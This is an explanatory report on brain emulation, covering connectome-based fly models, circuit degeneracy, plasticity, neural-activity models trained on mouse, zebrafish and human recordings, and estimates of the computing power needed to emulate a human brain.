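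Press accounts give different figures for the model's accuracy. Andregg's *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026) claims "91% behavior accuracy", while Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* gives 95 per cent. In the paper, 91 per cent of all 164 tested predictions matched experiments, but many of these predictions were about which neurons would respond. The 95 per cent may come from the 106 cell types, for which 101 predictions (95.3 per cent) were correct. Neither figure measures how often a simulated fly behaves like a real one.

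The test on 106 cell types was also easier than it looks. Only 14 of them made real flies extend the proboscis, so predicting "no" for every type would have been right 87 per cent of the time. The model did better, finding 10 of the 14 with one false alarm. Excluding this test, Shiu and colleagues put the model's accuracy at 84 per cent.

The model's errors show what it lacks. It failed to predict that a cell type called Phantom triggers feeding. Phantom probably works by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, but every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so Phantom had no activity to suppress. The model also missed the role of a cell type called Usnea. When the researchers disabled a gene that cells need to make neuropeptides, but only in Usnea, flies behaved as if Usnea were silent. Usnea therefore seems to rely on neuropeptide signalling, which the model leaves out.

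### Putting the fly in a body

Andregg's announcement came from Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that wants to upload human brains. In its March 2026 demonstration, a simulated fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The company connected Shiu's model to a simulated body; Shiu was part of its team. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains what controlled each part of the behaviour.

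| Part of the behaviour | What controlled it |
|---|---|
| Which output neurons fire in response to sugar or dust | The fly's wiring |
| How strongly each stimulus activates the sensory neurons | Settings that the team chose by hand |
| How the output neurons change speed and direction | Settings that the team chose by hand |
| How the legs move | Programs trained to imitate the walking of real flies |
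| Vision | A separate trained network, with little effect on behaviour |

The simulated brain chose among a few actions, somewhat as a driver uses a steering wheel and pedals without controlling the engine's parts. Eon Systems acknowledges that the demonstration doesn't prove structure alone can recover all of a fly's behaviour.

One difficulty was that the connectome covered only the brain and left out the nerve cord, which is roughly equivalent to a spinal cord and contains the neurons that move the fly's legs. A connectome of both, published in June 2026, suggests that local circuits throughout the nervous system control much of the fly's behaviour (The Transmitter, *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*).

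*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) models 172,433 neurons from this map, using Shiu's settings for all of them. The researchers first tested 15 pathways whose role in real flies was already known, and seven met the written criteria for success. A pathway usually worked if it supplied at least 2 per cent of its target's input synapses.

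Some of the others failed for reasons the researchers could identify. For example, an approaching object activates a large neuron called the giant fibre, which makes a real fly jump. In the model, the giant fibre fired, but the motor neuron for jumping did not. In a real fly, the two neurons are connected partly by gap junctions, which carry current directly between cells, but the connectome does not include these junctions. When the researchers added a connection by hand, the motor neuron fired.

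They then put the model in a simulated body and had 20 simulated flies search nine arenas for 32 sources of odour. With the real wiring, the flies reached 95 per cent of the sources. When the researchers shuffled the connections but kept the number per neuron the same, the flies reached 18 per cent. When they replayed a successful fly's leg commands from a slightly different starting direction, without sensory feedback, the body reached 2 per cent.

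This is good evidence that the wiring and the senses both mattered, but Minnick and colleagues wrote the steering rule themselves instead of leaving steering to the wiring. The rule compared the odour on the left and right and multiplied the difference by a number from the simulated brain that represented how attractive the odour was. Without the mushroom body, a region that flies use to learn about odours, the simulated flies stopped approaching food. When the researchers fixed the attractiveness number at roughly its normal value, the damaged flies again reached every source in a test arena. The brain therefore contributed to steering mainly by rating the odour as attractive.

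### Different circuits with the same behaviour

A model that accurately reproduces one animal's behaviour may still have the wrong internal parameters, because many different combinations of neurons and synapses can produce the same activity. Neuroscientists call this degeneracy.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, studied a small circuit in the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of neurons that controls stomach movements. They simplified the circuit to three cells that take turns firing in a cycle of about 1.5 seconds. They gave each of the circuit's seven synapses five or six possible strengths, used five or six versions of each cell, and simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

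Of these circuits, 452,516, or 2.2 per cent, matched recordings from 99 lobsters on all 15 features of the rhythm that the researchers measured. Most combinations failed, so the values mattered, but the successful circuits had little else in common. Six of the seven synapses could take any strength from zero to the maximum, and every combination of cells could produce a normal rhythm with suitable synapses. Circuits with identical synapses but different cells could also produce very different rhythms.

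In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether a search like this can show how much real animals vary. Prinz and colleagues note that the same neuron can have several times as many channels of a given type in one animal as in another. Still, lobsters might use only a small part of the range that works in the model.

According to *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, perturbations can reveal hidden differences between circuits that seem identical under normal conditions. Two lobsters with the same rhythm might therefore react differently to a drug, and a model fitted only to the rhythm could predict the wrong reaction. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025), a more recent study of the same circuit, found that changes to the cells' own channels disrupted the rhythm more easily than changes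 to the synapses did. This is a problem for modellers who rely on connectomes, which give much more information about synapses than about channels.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, examined what a connectome leaves undetermined in larger networks. They created an artificial "teacher" network to stand in for a real brain, then trained a "student" network with the same wiring but different neuron and synapse properties to reproduce the teacher's activity. The shared wiring was often not enough to make the student's activity match. According to a World Wide seminar summary of this work (2024), recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons could remove the ambiguity. If real brains work similarly, researchers would need a connectome and recordings from only some of the neurons.

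### Learning, drugs and hormones

The models by Shiu and Eon Systems have fixed connections, so they can hold information briefly as ongoing activity but can't learn. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that a human emulation with fixed connections would be severely confused.

To make a model learn, researchers have to add a rule for plasticity. A typical one for learning from punishment is

Δw = −η e d

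where w is the strength of a synapse, e is how active its input neuron has been recently, d is a chemical signal that accompanies the punishment, and η sets the speed of learning. An odour activates certain neurons, the punishment weakens their synapses, and the odour becomes less attractive.

A realistic plasticity rule of this sort can produce unrealistic learning if the neural activity it depends on is wrong. Minnick and colleagues added such a rule to one class of synapse in the mushroom body, along with an artificial dopamine signal. Before training, all 20 simulated flies reached the odour. After six episodes that paired the odour with the signal, none did. But the flies also learned to avoid the odour when the signal came without it. In a real fly, an odour activates 5 to 10 per cent of the neurons that send signals through these synapses. In the model it activated 68 per cent, and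 most of them stayed active without the odour, so the rule weakened their synapses anyway. After the researchers reduced the strength of one other class of synapse to 15 per cent of its original value, the flies learned only when the odour and the signal came together.

In a living brain, chemistry produces the rule. Sandberg and Bostrom report that scientists have linked about 200 chemicals to synaptic plasticity, and that long-lasting changes also require cells to switch genes on or off. Hormones and many drugs act on receptors that start chains of reactions inside the cell. These reactions can change which genes are active, or how easily a synapse strengthens, without immediately changing any voltage.

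Some of the processes that affect a neuron's behaviour take hours. Byrnes (2023), in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, describes how animals learn to avoid a food that made them ill. They form the aversion if the nausea comes a few hours after the meal, but not if it comes after a few minutes or a few days. This seems to involve two chemical changes in certain neurons. Both begin 15 to 30 minutes after a new taste, and one fades after about three hours and the other after about eight. An experimenter who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depends only on the last few seconds would never discover them.

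These examples suggest that researchers need molecular detail to find the rules, but not necessarily to run a model that follows them. Sandberg and Bostrom think a handful of variables per synapse would probably cover most observed plasticity, since many of the chemicals may do the same job. If a pharmacologist already knows that a drug halves the speed of learning, she can halve η in a simple model and see how behaviour changes. To predict the effects of a new drug, she needs a model that includes the molecules it binds to.

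### Copying a brain without understanding it

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap relies on the hypothesis that researchers can emulate a brain without understanding how it works as a whole. They would need a database of its parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. If synchronised brain waves turn out to be important for thought, a correct model of the neurons will produce them even if nobody knows what they do. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that researchers would still need some understanding to decide which data to collect and to test the result.

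Byrnes, who thinks this approach will fail, quotes the economist Robin Hanson's case for it. Hanson argues that brains evolved to process signals reliably, so the physical features that carry signals should be largely independent of everything else going on in a cell. Engineers have built artificial ears that restore hearing without reproducing most of the ear's biology.

Byrnes replies with examples of biology that doesn't separate so neatly. When a mother nurses, certain neurons in her brain release the hormone oxytocin in synchronised pulses every few minutes. Researchers took decades to build a model that produces these pulses from the properties of the individual cells, partly because the cells release chemicals from branches that normally receive signals. It took that long even though the neurons were unusually easy to study and the researchers knew what result they were looking for.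 Someone who understood the purpose of the pulses could simply have programmed the model to release oxytocin every few minutes during nursing.

Byrnes therefore prefers to reverse-engineer the brain first. Researchers would work out what each circuit does and write a program with understandable parts, then use a scan to fill in what a particular person has learned. He argues that this might not take much more work, because the brain may contain as many odd types of neuron and synapse as types of circuit. Both approaches start with a human connectome, so the disagreement doesn't affect the first step.

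The disagreement is mainly about how to correct mistakes. If experimenters could measure how every type of neuron behaves in all relevant conditions, they could assemble the parts and trust the result. If some measurements are missing, the model will behave wrongly, and researchers who don't know what a circuit is for will struggle to find out why.

The fly models provide some evidence for each side. Shiu's model correctly predicted what the Ir94e neurons do when researchers were wrong about their purpose. But Minnick and colleagues found the missing gap junctions because they already knew that the giant fibre makes flies jump. Similarly, Lappalainen and colleagues found in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024) that wiring was not enough to predict which neurons respond to movement in which direction. They also had to train their model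 on a visual task, which required them to know what the circuit is for. Copying seems to work for some short, simple responses without much understanding. For more complicated behaviour, researchers have so far needed to know roughly what the model should produce, which they don't know for much of the human brain.

The worm is weaker evidence. Byrnes includes it among his eight examples, but he later commented that the failure to emulate it has less bearing on human emulation than one reader had assumed, because someone closely involved in the worm research remained optimistic.

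### Testing a brain model

Researchers can test a brain model against recordings they didn't use to build it, against the effects of interventions, or against an animal's behaviour. Recordings are the easiest to compare because they give a value for every neuron at every moment. But as with neurons A and B, a model can predict undisturbed activity well while getting its causes wrong. Such tests also provide little evidence of how well the model predicts activity in situations that didn't occur during the recording.

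Interventions are therefore more informative. Experimenters can silence a neuron with light and check whether the rest of the brain changes as the model predicts. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, researchers compared models trained on brain recordings and found that some realistic features improved predictions of such experiments in mice. They tested features including spiking neurons and separate excitatory and inhibitory cells. Experimenters can't try every intervention, because a brain with 140,000 neurons has about 9.8 billion pairs that they could silence together. They have to choose the ones that are likely to expose errors in the model.

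Testing a brain model by its behaviour in a simulated body checks the whole system at once, including how an animal's movements affect what it senses. It is also the easiest test to pass for the wrong reasons. Minnick and colleagues describe a project in which other researchers connected a worm's neural wiring to a simulated fly body and trained a program to translate the worm's neural activity into leg movements. The body walked like a fly, so the program had evidently learned to produce walking regardless of which animal's nervous system was attached.

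A shuffled version of the wiring is a useful control. If it performs as well as the real connectome, the behaviour must come from something other than the specific wiring. Even when the wiring matters, good performance doesn't identify the mechanism. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained 3,400 artificial networks on four tasks and found that networks with similar performance could work very differently inside.

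To find out how much detail is needed, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest building the most detailed model possible and simplifying it until its behaviour noticeably changes. For example, a researcher might model each neuron as a single point instead of many compartments, then check whether the model still responds correctly to a drug. The detailed model would first have to match a real animal, and Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with worms, young zebrafish and flies. For each species, they want researchers to record brain activity in individual animals, then map the wiring and molecules of the same brains. Datasets that combine activity and wiring from one animal are still extremely rare, even without the molecular data.

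## Learning from brain recordings instead of copying the wiring

Researchers who start from a connectome have to find out separately how each neuron responds to its inputs. They can avoid this by training an artificial network on recordings of brain activity, sometimes together with records of what the animal saw and did. This produces a neural-activity model, which, like a learned imitation, need not resemble a brain in its inner workings. But because its training data come from inside the head, it has to predict the activity of neurons or patches of brain tissue, not just behavior such as which button someone presses.

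### From recording to prediction

In animals, researchers often record brain activity with calcium imaging. They alter an animal's genes so that its neurons glow more brightly when active, then film the brain through a microscope. This gives them a series of brightness values for each neuron, which they line up with the stimulus, such as a video, and often with the animal's movements.

They then divide the recording, typically using 70 per cent for training, 10 per cent for choosing between versions of the model and 20 per cent for the final test. At each moment t the network calculates a prediction:

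âₜ = f(sₜ, bₜ, aₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₂, …)

Here s is the stimulus, b is the animal's behaviour and a is the recorded activity. Many models use only some of these inputs. The training program compares the prediction â with the activity that followed, adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. A common measure is the mean absolute error over N neurons:

MAE = (1/N) Σ |âₙ − aₙ|

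If two neurons have activities of 0.2 and 0.5 and the network predicts 0.3 and 0.1, its errors are 0.1 and 0.4, so the mean absolute error is 0.25.

Neurons respond a little differently each time the same video plays. Researchers often correct for this by dividing a model's correlation with the recording by the highest correlation they think any model could reach. The result is called the normalised correlation. They correct for people's inconsistent survey answers in a similar way.

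A good score means more when the test differs more from the training data. Predicting brain activity during the next few minutes of a familiar kind of video is fairly easy. Predicting it for a new kind of image or a new animal is harder, and predicting the effect of a brain intervention absent from the training data is harder still.

### The mouse visual cortex

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice. The mice watched videos with their heads held still, but could walk on a treadmill. One part of the researchers' network uses eye tracking to work out what reached the mouse's eye, and another takes in its running speed and pupil size. A large shared core turns all this into visual features, and a final "readout" calculates each neuron's activity from those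 features. In simplified form:

âₙ = Σ wₙₖ hₖ(xₙ, yₙ)

The core supplies hₖ, the value of feature k, at (xₙ, yₙ), the place in the image that neuron n responds to. The 512 weights wₙₖ describe how much that neuron responds to each feature.

The researchers trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight of the mice. They then froze it and fitted only the other parts to new mice. For comparison, they trained complete networks on each new mouse alone.

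| Goal | Recording needed with the shared core | Recording needed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised correlation above 0.65 on new natural videos | Under 30 minutes | Over 60 minutes |
| Normalised correlation above 0.55 on drifting patches of stripes | 16 minutes | Over an hour |

The training data contained only natural videos, so the stripes were a new type of stimulus. The shared core also improved predictions for photographs, flashing spots, moving dots and noise patterns. The predictions therefore generalized beyond the training distribution, although in every test the mouse's head was fixed and it was looking at a screen.

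Neuroscientists have long measured which angle of line or edge each visual neuron responds to most strongly. Wang and colleagues measured this in the model and in living mice. For the 11 per cent of neurons that were most selective for angle in the model, the two results typically differed by 4 degrees. An experimenter could therefore make such measurements in the model and use the limited time with the animal for something else.

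The model also contained information about anatomy. In a project called MICrONS, researchers recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one mouse, then mapped the wiring of the same cubic millimetre of its brain. Wang and colleagues fitted their model to the activity alone and treated each neuron's 512 weights as a barcode. A simple statistical method used the barcodes to identify which of four visual areas a neuron belonged to with 68 per cent accuracy, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and which of 11 cell types it was with 32 per cent accuracy, compared with 9 per cent for guessing. The barcodes improved predictions of cell type even when the method was also given each neuron's depth, so they did not merely reflect the fact that cell types lie at different depths and deeper recordings are noisier.

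Other MICrONS researchers found that the barcodes help predict which neurons connect, beyond what physical closeness would suggest. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* used the model to study what those connections do. Neurons on the receiving side of a synapse tended to tolerate more variation in an image than the neurons that sent them signals. In the study's main experiments, which tested predictions directly, the researchers recorded mouse neurons' responses to 5,100 photographs, trained a network on them, used it to design new images for particular neurons, and showed those images to the same neurons. This is a demanding test because the network's predictions determine what the animal sees, but it changes only the stimulus, not the brain.

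### Forecasting activity in fish and worms

A young zebrafish is transparent, so researchers can film almost its whole brain at once. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-hour recording of 71,721 neurons in one fish as a standard forecasting test. The fish saw eight types of visual display, such as moving stripes and flashes, and spent time in darkness. A model is given either four or 256 readings, taken about 0.9 seconds apart, and has to predict the next 32, which cover roughly 30 seconds.

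The researchers compared the models with two simple rules. One predicts that each neuron will stay at its recent average, and the other predicts its average response to whatever stage the display has reached. Most models beat both rules overall, but their advantage was unreliable when they predicted further ahead. When the models received four readings and had to predict activity 30 seconds ahead, only 53 of 120 runs beat the rule based on the display, though the models did better with 256 readings.

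According to *Aster* (2026), which describes an AI system that writes and improves scientific programs, the best model designed by people had a mean absolute error of 0.0182 one step ahead, or about 1.8 per cent of a neuron's baseline brightness. Aster produced a model that matched this error with 190 times less computation. An error this small can be easy to achieve when most neurons are quiet. If 98 neurons out of 100 don't change and the other two jump by 0.5, a forecast of no change has an error of only 0.01, even though it misses both jumps. The comparison with simple rules is therefore more informative than the error alone.

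Lueckmann and colleagues found no clear sign that combining information across neurons improved the models that used the brightness series. A model that predicts each neuron mainly from its own past could forecast well without representing how neurons affect one another. The recording is about a hundred times too slow to follow the fastest spikes. The researchers expect models trained on this fish to be less accurate on others, because wiring varies between fish. They are mapping the same fish's wiring, which will let modellers combine the wiring data with the recordings.

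More data should improve the forecasts. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Simeon and colleagues trained networks on recordings from 284 roundworms to predict activity one step ahead. For the type of network that improved fastest, doubling the data divided the error by about 1.57. The error E therefore falls with the amount of data D roughly as

E ∝ D^(−0.65)

If this trend continued, halving the error would take 2.9 times as much data, or about 820 worms recorded for as long as the first 284. A tenfold reduction would take about 34 times as much, or nearly 10,000 worms. These figures are probably optimistic for large reductions, because noise in the neurons causes some error that no amount of data can remove. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) instead fitted published results from several models with an S-shaped curve, in which longer recordings eventually stop helping.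 The worm networks received no information about what the worms sensed or did, so more recordings of the same kind might not do much to improve predictions of behaviour.

### Using brain signals to teach a model

Some researchers and writers have proposed using brain recordings to build better imitations of people. The essayist Gwern set out the idea in *WBE and DRL*, begun in 2018, and credited it to an online commentator called starspawn0. Developers usually train a network to recognise photographs by giving it a label for each one, such as "cat". A brain scan of someone looking at the same photograph contains thousands of numbers, which may reflect what the person noticed and how similar the photograph seemed to other photographs. A network trained to match both the scan and the label could learn more from each example.

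One of Gwern's suggestions is to penalise a network when it treats two images as similar but the brain responds to them very differently. Training could then minimise

L = L_label + λ Σ (d_network − d_brain)²

The first term is the ordinary error on the labels. The second term uses d, the distance between the responses to a pair of images, and λ, the weight given to the brain data. Gwern thinks brain signals could be especially useful for things people struggle to put into words, such as moral judgements or feelings of safety. The aim would be to learn what human brains have in common rather than to copy one person.

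The neuroscientist Catalin Mitelut focuses more on emulating individuals. In a talk for the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, he proposed "lo-fi" whole-brain emulation as an easier goal than recording every neuron. Researchers would combine partial brain recordings with long, precise records of natural behaviour, then test the model with a version of the Turing test. Mitelut has started with rodents, recording their behaviour for weeks at a time. A lo-fi emulation would not meet Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of emulation, because it could reproduce the animal's behaviour through different internal processes.

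A model of a person built from interviews lacks any memory the person never mentioned. Brain recordings could supply some of these memories, but only those that affect brain activity during the recording. If a woman doesn't think about a childhood afternoon during her scans, the data may contain no usable trace of it, even though her synapses still store it.

There is little evidence so far that brain data improve a model of behaviour. Gwern lists about two dozen early studies, including some that used brain scans to guide image recognition, electrical signals from the scalp to classify music, and eye movements to shorten sentences. Gwern was surprised that such methods worked at all, but acknowledged that they weren't necessarily the best available and suspected that using more ordinary data would usually work better. These tasks also don't involve predicting a particular person's choices.

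There is better evidence that behaviour helps to predict brain activity than the reverse. Removing running speed and pupil size from Wang and colleagues' model reduced its accuracy by 2.8 per cent, and training Centaur on human choices improved its match with some brain scans. To test whether brain recordings help to predict behaviour, researchers could build two models of each person from the same interviews and add brain recordings to only one. A third model with somebody else's recordings would show whether any improvement came from the person's own brain. The researchers would also need to check whether a few more hours of interviews helped as much as the recordings.

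### How coarse human recordings are

Researchers can't film a healthy person's neurons as they do a fish's, so they mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood flow and oxygen that follow brain activity. fMRI records these changes in small blocks of the brain called voxels. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, a cubic millimetre of human cortex contains tens of thousands of cells, so even a voxel this small combines the activity of many neurons.

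TRIBE v2, which Meta released in March 2026, is one of the largest models of this kind. *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts*, in The Decoder, reports that Meta trained it on more than 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 people. The model predicts activity in 70,000 voxels from video, sound and text. On one high-quality dataset, its predictions correlated with the group's average response twice as strongly as the typical individual's scan did.

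The model does better than a single scan because it leaves out everything individual, so its advantage doesn't mean it describes a person's brain better than a scan of that person does. Suppose a quarter of the variation in each scan is common to everyone, and the rest comes from personal differences and noise. A single scan will have a correlation of 0.5 with the common pattern, while a model that predicts only the common pattern can reach 1. Researchers can also adjust a layer of TRIBE v2 to a new person, and a little extra training on that person's scans improves its accuracy.

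Infobae's *Meta construyó un modelo de IA que predice tu cerebro* (2026) reports that Meta's model reproduced several classic findings, such as a region that responds strongly to faces, without a new scan. Researchers could use it to choose promising experiments before paying for scanner time. But the model treats the brain as a passive observer and doesn't model decisions, actions or long-term memory. In IBM's *The brain in the machine*, its developers say its predictions still need experimental testing.

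### The Stanford project

In November 2026 Stanford University launched a much more intensive recording project. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of recordings from roughly 100 people over five years, funded by private donors. That is about 140 hours per person, compared with less than an hour and a half for TRIBE v2. The team was still waiting for ethical approval to recruit participants when Chan described the plans in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (2026).

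Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes a plan to combine two kinds of scanner. A 7-tesla fMRI machine can locate brain activity to about a millimetre but is poor at timing it, while a helmet of magnetic sensors can time activity to the millisecond but is poor at locating it. Ten rounds of experiments are planned. In the first, people will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, answer questions from memory and describe what they experienced. They will do this in one scanner and then the other, so the model will have to combine responses from different occasions. The team intends to test the model on conditions left out of its training, on other laboratories' data and against simpler models.

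The institute's most ambitious hypothesis is that a model made to match both kinds of recording, along with behaviour, will reveal activity in finer detail than either scanner can. The institute hopes this detail will rival that of recordings from inside the brain. This is difficult because many fine patterns produce the same coarse one. If two neighbouring groups of neurons have a combined activity of 10, a scanner that measures only the total can't distinguish 10 and 0 from 0 and 10. Timing and behaviour will rule out some possibilities, but nobody knows how many. Researchers could check the model's finer predictions against recordings from patients who already have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

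The Transmitter reports that questions remain about the project's scientific usefulness and feasibility. In a review described by The Brighter Side of News, a team led by Ruohan Zhang at the University of Warwick argues that measurement limits digital brain twins more than computing power does, and that a true twin would need repeated updates from the living person. In The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault disagree about whether a model that predicts brain activity also helps explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body.

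### Good forecasts from the wrong mechanism

This is hard to settle with a real brain because nobody knows its full mechanism. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) therefore used a simulated zebrafish in which they knew every connection among 36 neural units. The fish saw moving stripes in four arrangements. The researchers held one arrangement back and used an AI-guided search to write programs that predicted activity in the other three.

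The best program predicted new recordings of the three familiar arrangements better than standard methods did, but failed on the fourth. The researchers also nudged each unit in the program to see which others changed, and the pattern of influences was wrong. They then ran the search again and gave it a list of which units were connected, but not how strong each connection was or whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. This time the search found a program that closely recovered those details and also worked on the fourth arrangement.

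Judging models by their forecasts can even favour the wrong one. When the researchers removed the visual input from the fish's true circuit, it predicted activity less accurately than a guess that activity would stay the same. The circuit goes quiet without input, whereas the stripes had kept the fish's units active. A benchmark that left out the stimulus would therefore have ranked the true mechanism below that guess. A real brain is probably harder to work out than this small circuit, where the researchers could observe every unit perfectly.

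Neural-activity models are most useful for questions close to their training data, such as how visual neurons will respond to a new film or which of a thousand images is worth showing to an animal. They can't be trusted to predict the effects of an untried lesion. Wang and colleagues' model predicts every neuron's activity from the shared core, and no recorded neuron acts as an input to another. Deleting one neuron from the readout therefore leaves the predictions for all the others unchanged, whereas in a living cortex its neighbours would lose an input.

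A new drug poses a similar problem, because the model has no ion channels or receptors for the drug to act on. If researchers trained a model on recordings from animals given low and high doses of a known drug, with the dose as an input, it might predict the effect of a medium dose. It would have no basis for predicting the effect of a drug that acts on a different receptor.

The Stanford team hopes eventually to predict the effects of interventions too. Daniel Yamins, one of its members, told Chan that he wants to know where to disturb a diseased brain to make it healthy. To find out, the team would need not only recordings of people watching films but also either recordings from people before and after treatments that change brain activity or reliable information about how brain regions influence one another.

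## What it would cost to run an emulated person

Researchers can use a model with ion channels and synapses to answer questions about drugs and lesions that they can't answer with a neural-activity model, but it needs far more computing power. Nobody can measure how much computing power a human emulation needs, because none exists, so researchers count the parts of a brain and multiply by the arithmetic each part would need. They usually give the result in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation adds or multiplies two decimal numbers.

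### The 2008 estimates

For each level of detail, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated

FLOP/s = parts × operations per part at each step × steps per second

| What the model represents | Parts | Operations per part | Steps per second | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹³ | 1 | 100 | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| Spiking neurons | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 1,000 | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
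| Electrical compartments within neurons | 10¹⁵ | 1,000 | 10⁴ | 10²² | 10,000 |
| Small molecules in each compartment | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | 10⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ |
| Proteins and gene activity | 10¹⁹ | 1,000 | 10⁴ | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁰ | 1,000 | 10⁴ | 10²⁷ | 10⁸ |
| Positions of protein complexes | 10²¹ | 1,000 | 10⁶ | 10³⁰ | 10⁹ |
| Individual molecules | 10²⁵ | 1,000 | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |

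People who cite the roadmap usually leave out the last row and give a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s. The three middle columns show where those fifteen orders of magnitude come from. Between the first row and the second-to-last, the number of parts grows by a factor of 10⁸, the operations per part by 10³ and the steps per second by 10⁴. The range is so wide because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs, so knowing more about computers would hardly narrow it.

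Estimates of the computing power needed differ by a factor of ten million even within the range of detail that most participants in the 2007 workshop favoured, from spiking neurons to small molecules. The individual estimates are also rough. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, notes that the numbers given for spiking neurons multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times the stated total.

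### Matching a brain's abilities

Carlsmith's own estimate, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is often quoted alongside the roadmap's, but he was addressing a different question. He estimated how much computing power would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain does, by any method. The report draws on conversations with more than 30 experts and compares several ways of making the estimate.

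The most common way to estimate how much computation a brain emulation needs is to count the spikes that arrive at synapses. If 10¹¹ neurons each have 10⁴ connections and fire once a second, 10¹⁵ spikes arrive every second, so one operation per spike gives 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Carlsmith considers 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible with this approach, depending on the firing rate and on how much work each spike represents. Another approach starts with a part of the brain whose job engineers can already do. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer needs about 10⁹ calculations a second to do what the retina does, and scaled this up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, which suggests an upper limit of about 10²² irreversible operations a second for a brain that runs on 20 watts.

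Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and sees an under 10 per cent chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. He assumes for both figures that the right software exists, which may be very hard to write, and that the computer has enough memory.

The estimate of 10¹⁵ considers only a system's inputs and outputs, and deliberately leaves out consciousness, moral status and personal identity. An emulation needs more computation because it also has to reproduce the process in between. A pocket calculator adds up a column of figures in a few operations, but an emulation of a bookkeeper would do the same sum while also updating the synapses she uses to smell coffee and keep her balance. The estimate is therefore relevant to getting the bookkeeper's work done, but it doesn't cover the computation needed to copy her.

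### Counting the operations

Zanichelli and colleagues work out the demands of two specific models of a human brain. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five compartments with Hodgkin-Huxley ion channels. Its synapses follow the Tsodyks-Markram model, in which heavy use depletes a synapse's resources, which then recover.

The program moves forward in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10⁴ steps a second. At each step it updates three numbers for every synapse: the stock, the share of the stock that the next spike will release, and the current flowing into the receiving neuron. This takes about eight operations. For 170 trillion synapses,

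1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 10⁴ × 8 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

Each neuron takes about 345 operations a step, or roughly 70 per compartment. For 86 billion neurons,

8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁴ × 345 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Synapses account for about 98 per cent of the computation. The total could be several times higher, because estimates of the number of synapses in a human brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The model also omits long-term plasticity, neuromodulation and all cells other than neurons.

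Zanichelli and colleagues compare the result with Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips built by the AI company xAI, which can in theory exceed 10²⁰ FLOP/s. This comparison is too favourable because the chips reach such speeds with special circuits for multiplying large tables of numbers, which suit language models but not the scattered connections of a brain. An H100's general-purpose circuits manage about 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, so 100,000 chips provide 6.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, about half of what this emulation needs to run as fast as a living brain.

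### Skipping idle synapses

Most of this arithmetic is wasted. Recordings from human patients typically show resting firing rates of 0.5 to 4 spikes a second, so the program updates each synapse thousands of times for every spike that reaches it. In the meantime, nothing happens except that the synapse's three numbers drift back towards their resting values along known curves. For the stock of resources x, which is 1 when full,

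x(t + Δ) = 1 − [1 − x(t)]e^(−Δ/τ)

Here Δ is the time since the last update and τ sets the speed of recovery. Suppose a spike leaves a synapse with 40 per cent of its stock, τ is 0.2 seconds and the next spike arrives 0.4 seconds later. The stock has then recovered to 1 − 0.6e⁻², or 92 per cent. The program finds this with one calculation instead of 4,000 small steps. Programmers call this an event-driven simulation, because the program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives.

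Each such update is more work than an ordinary step, at about 100 operations, mostly to calculate the exponentials. But if every synapse receives one spike a second, the synapses now need only

1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 1 × 100 = 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

This is 800 times less than before. Simulating the neurons still takes 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, because the Hodgkin-Huxley equations have no simple solution that lets a program jump ahead. The total falls to about 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, 1/44 of the original figure, and the neurons now account for nearly all of it.

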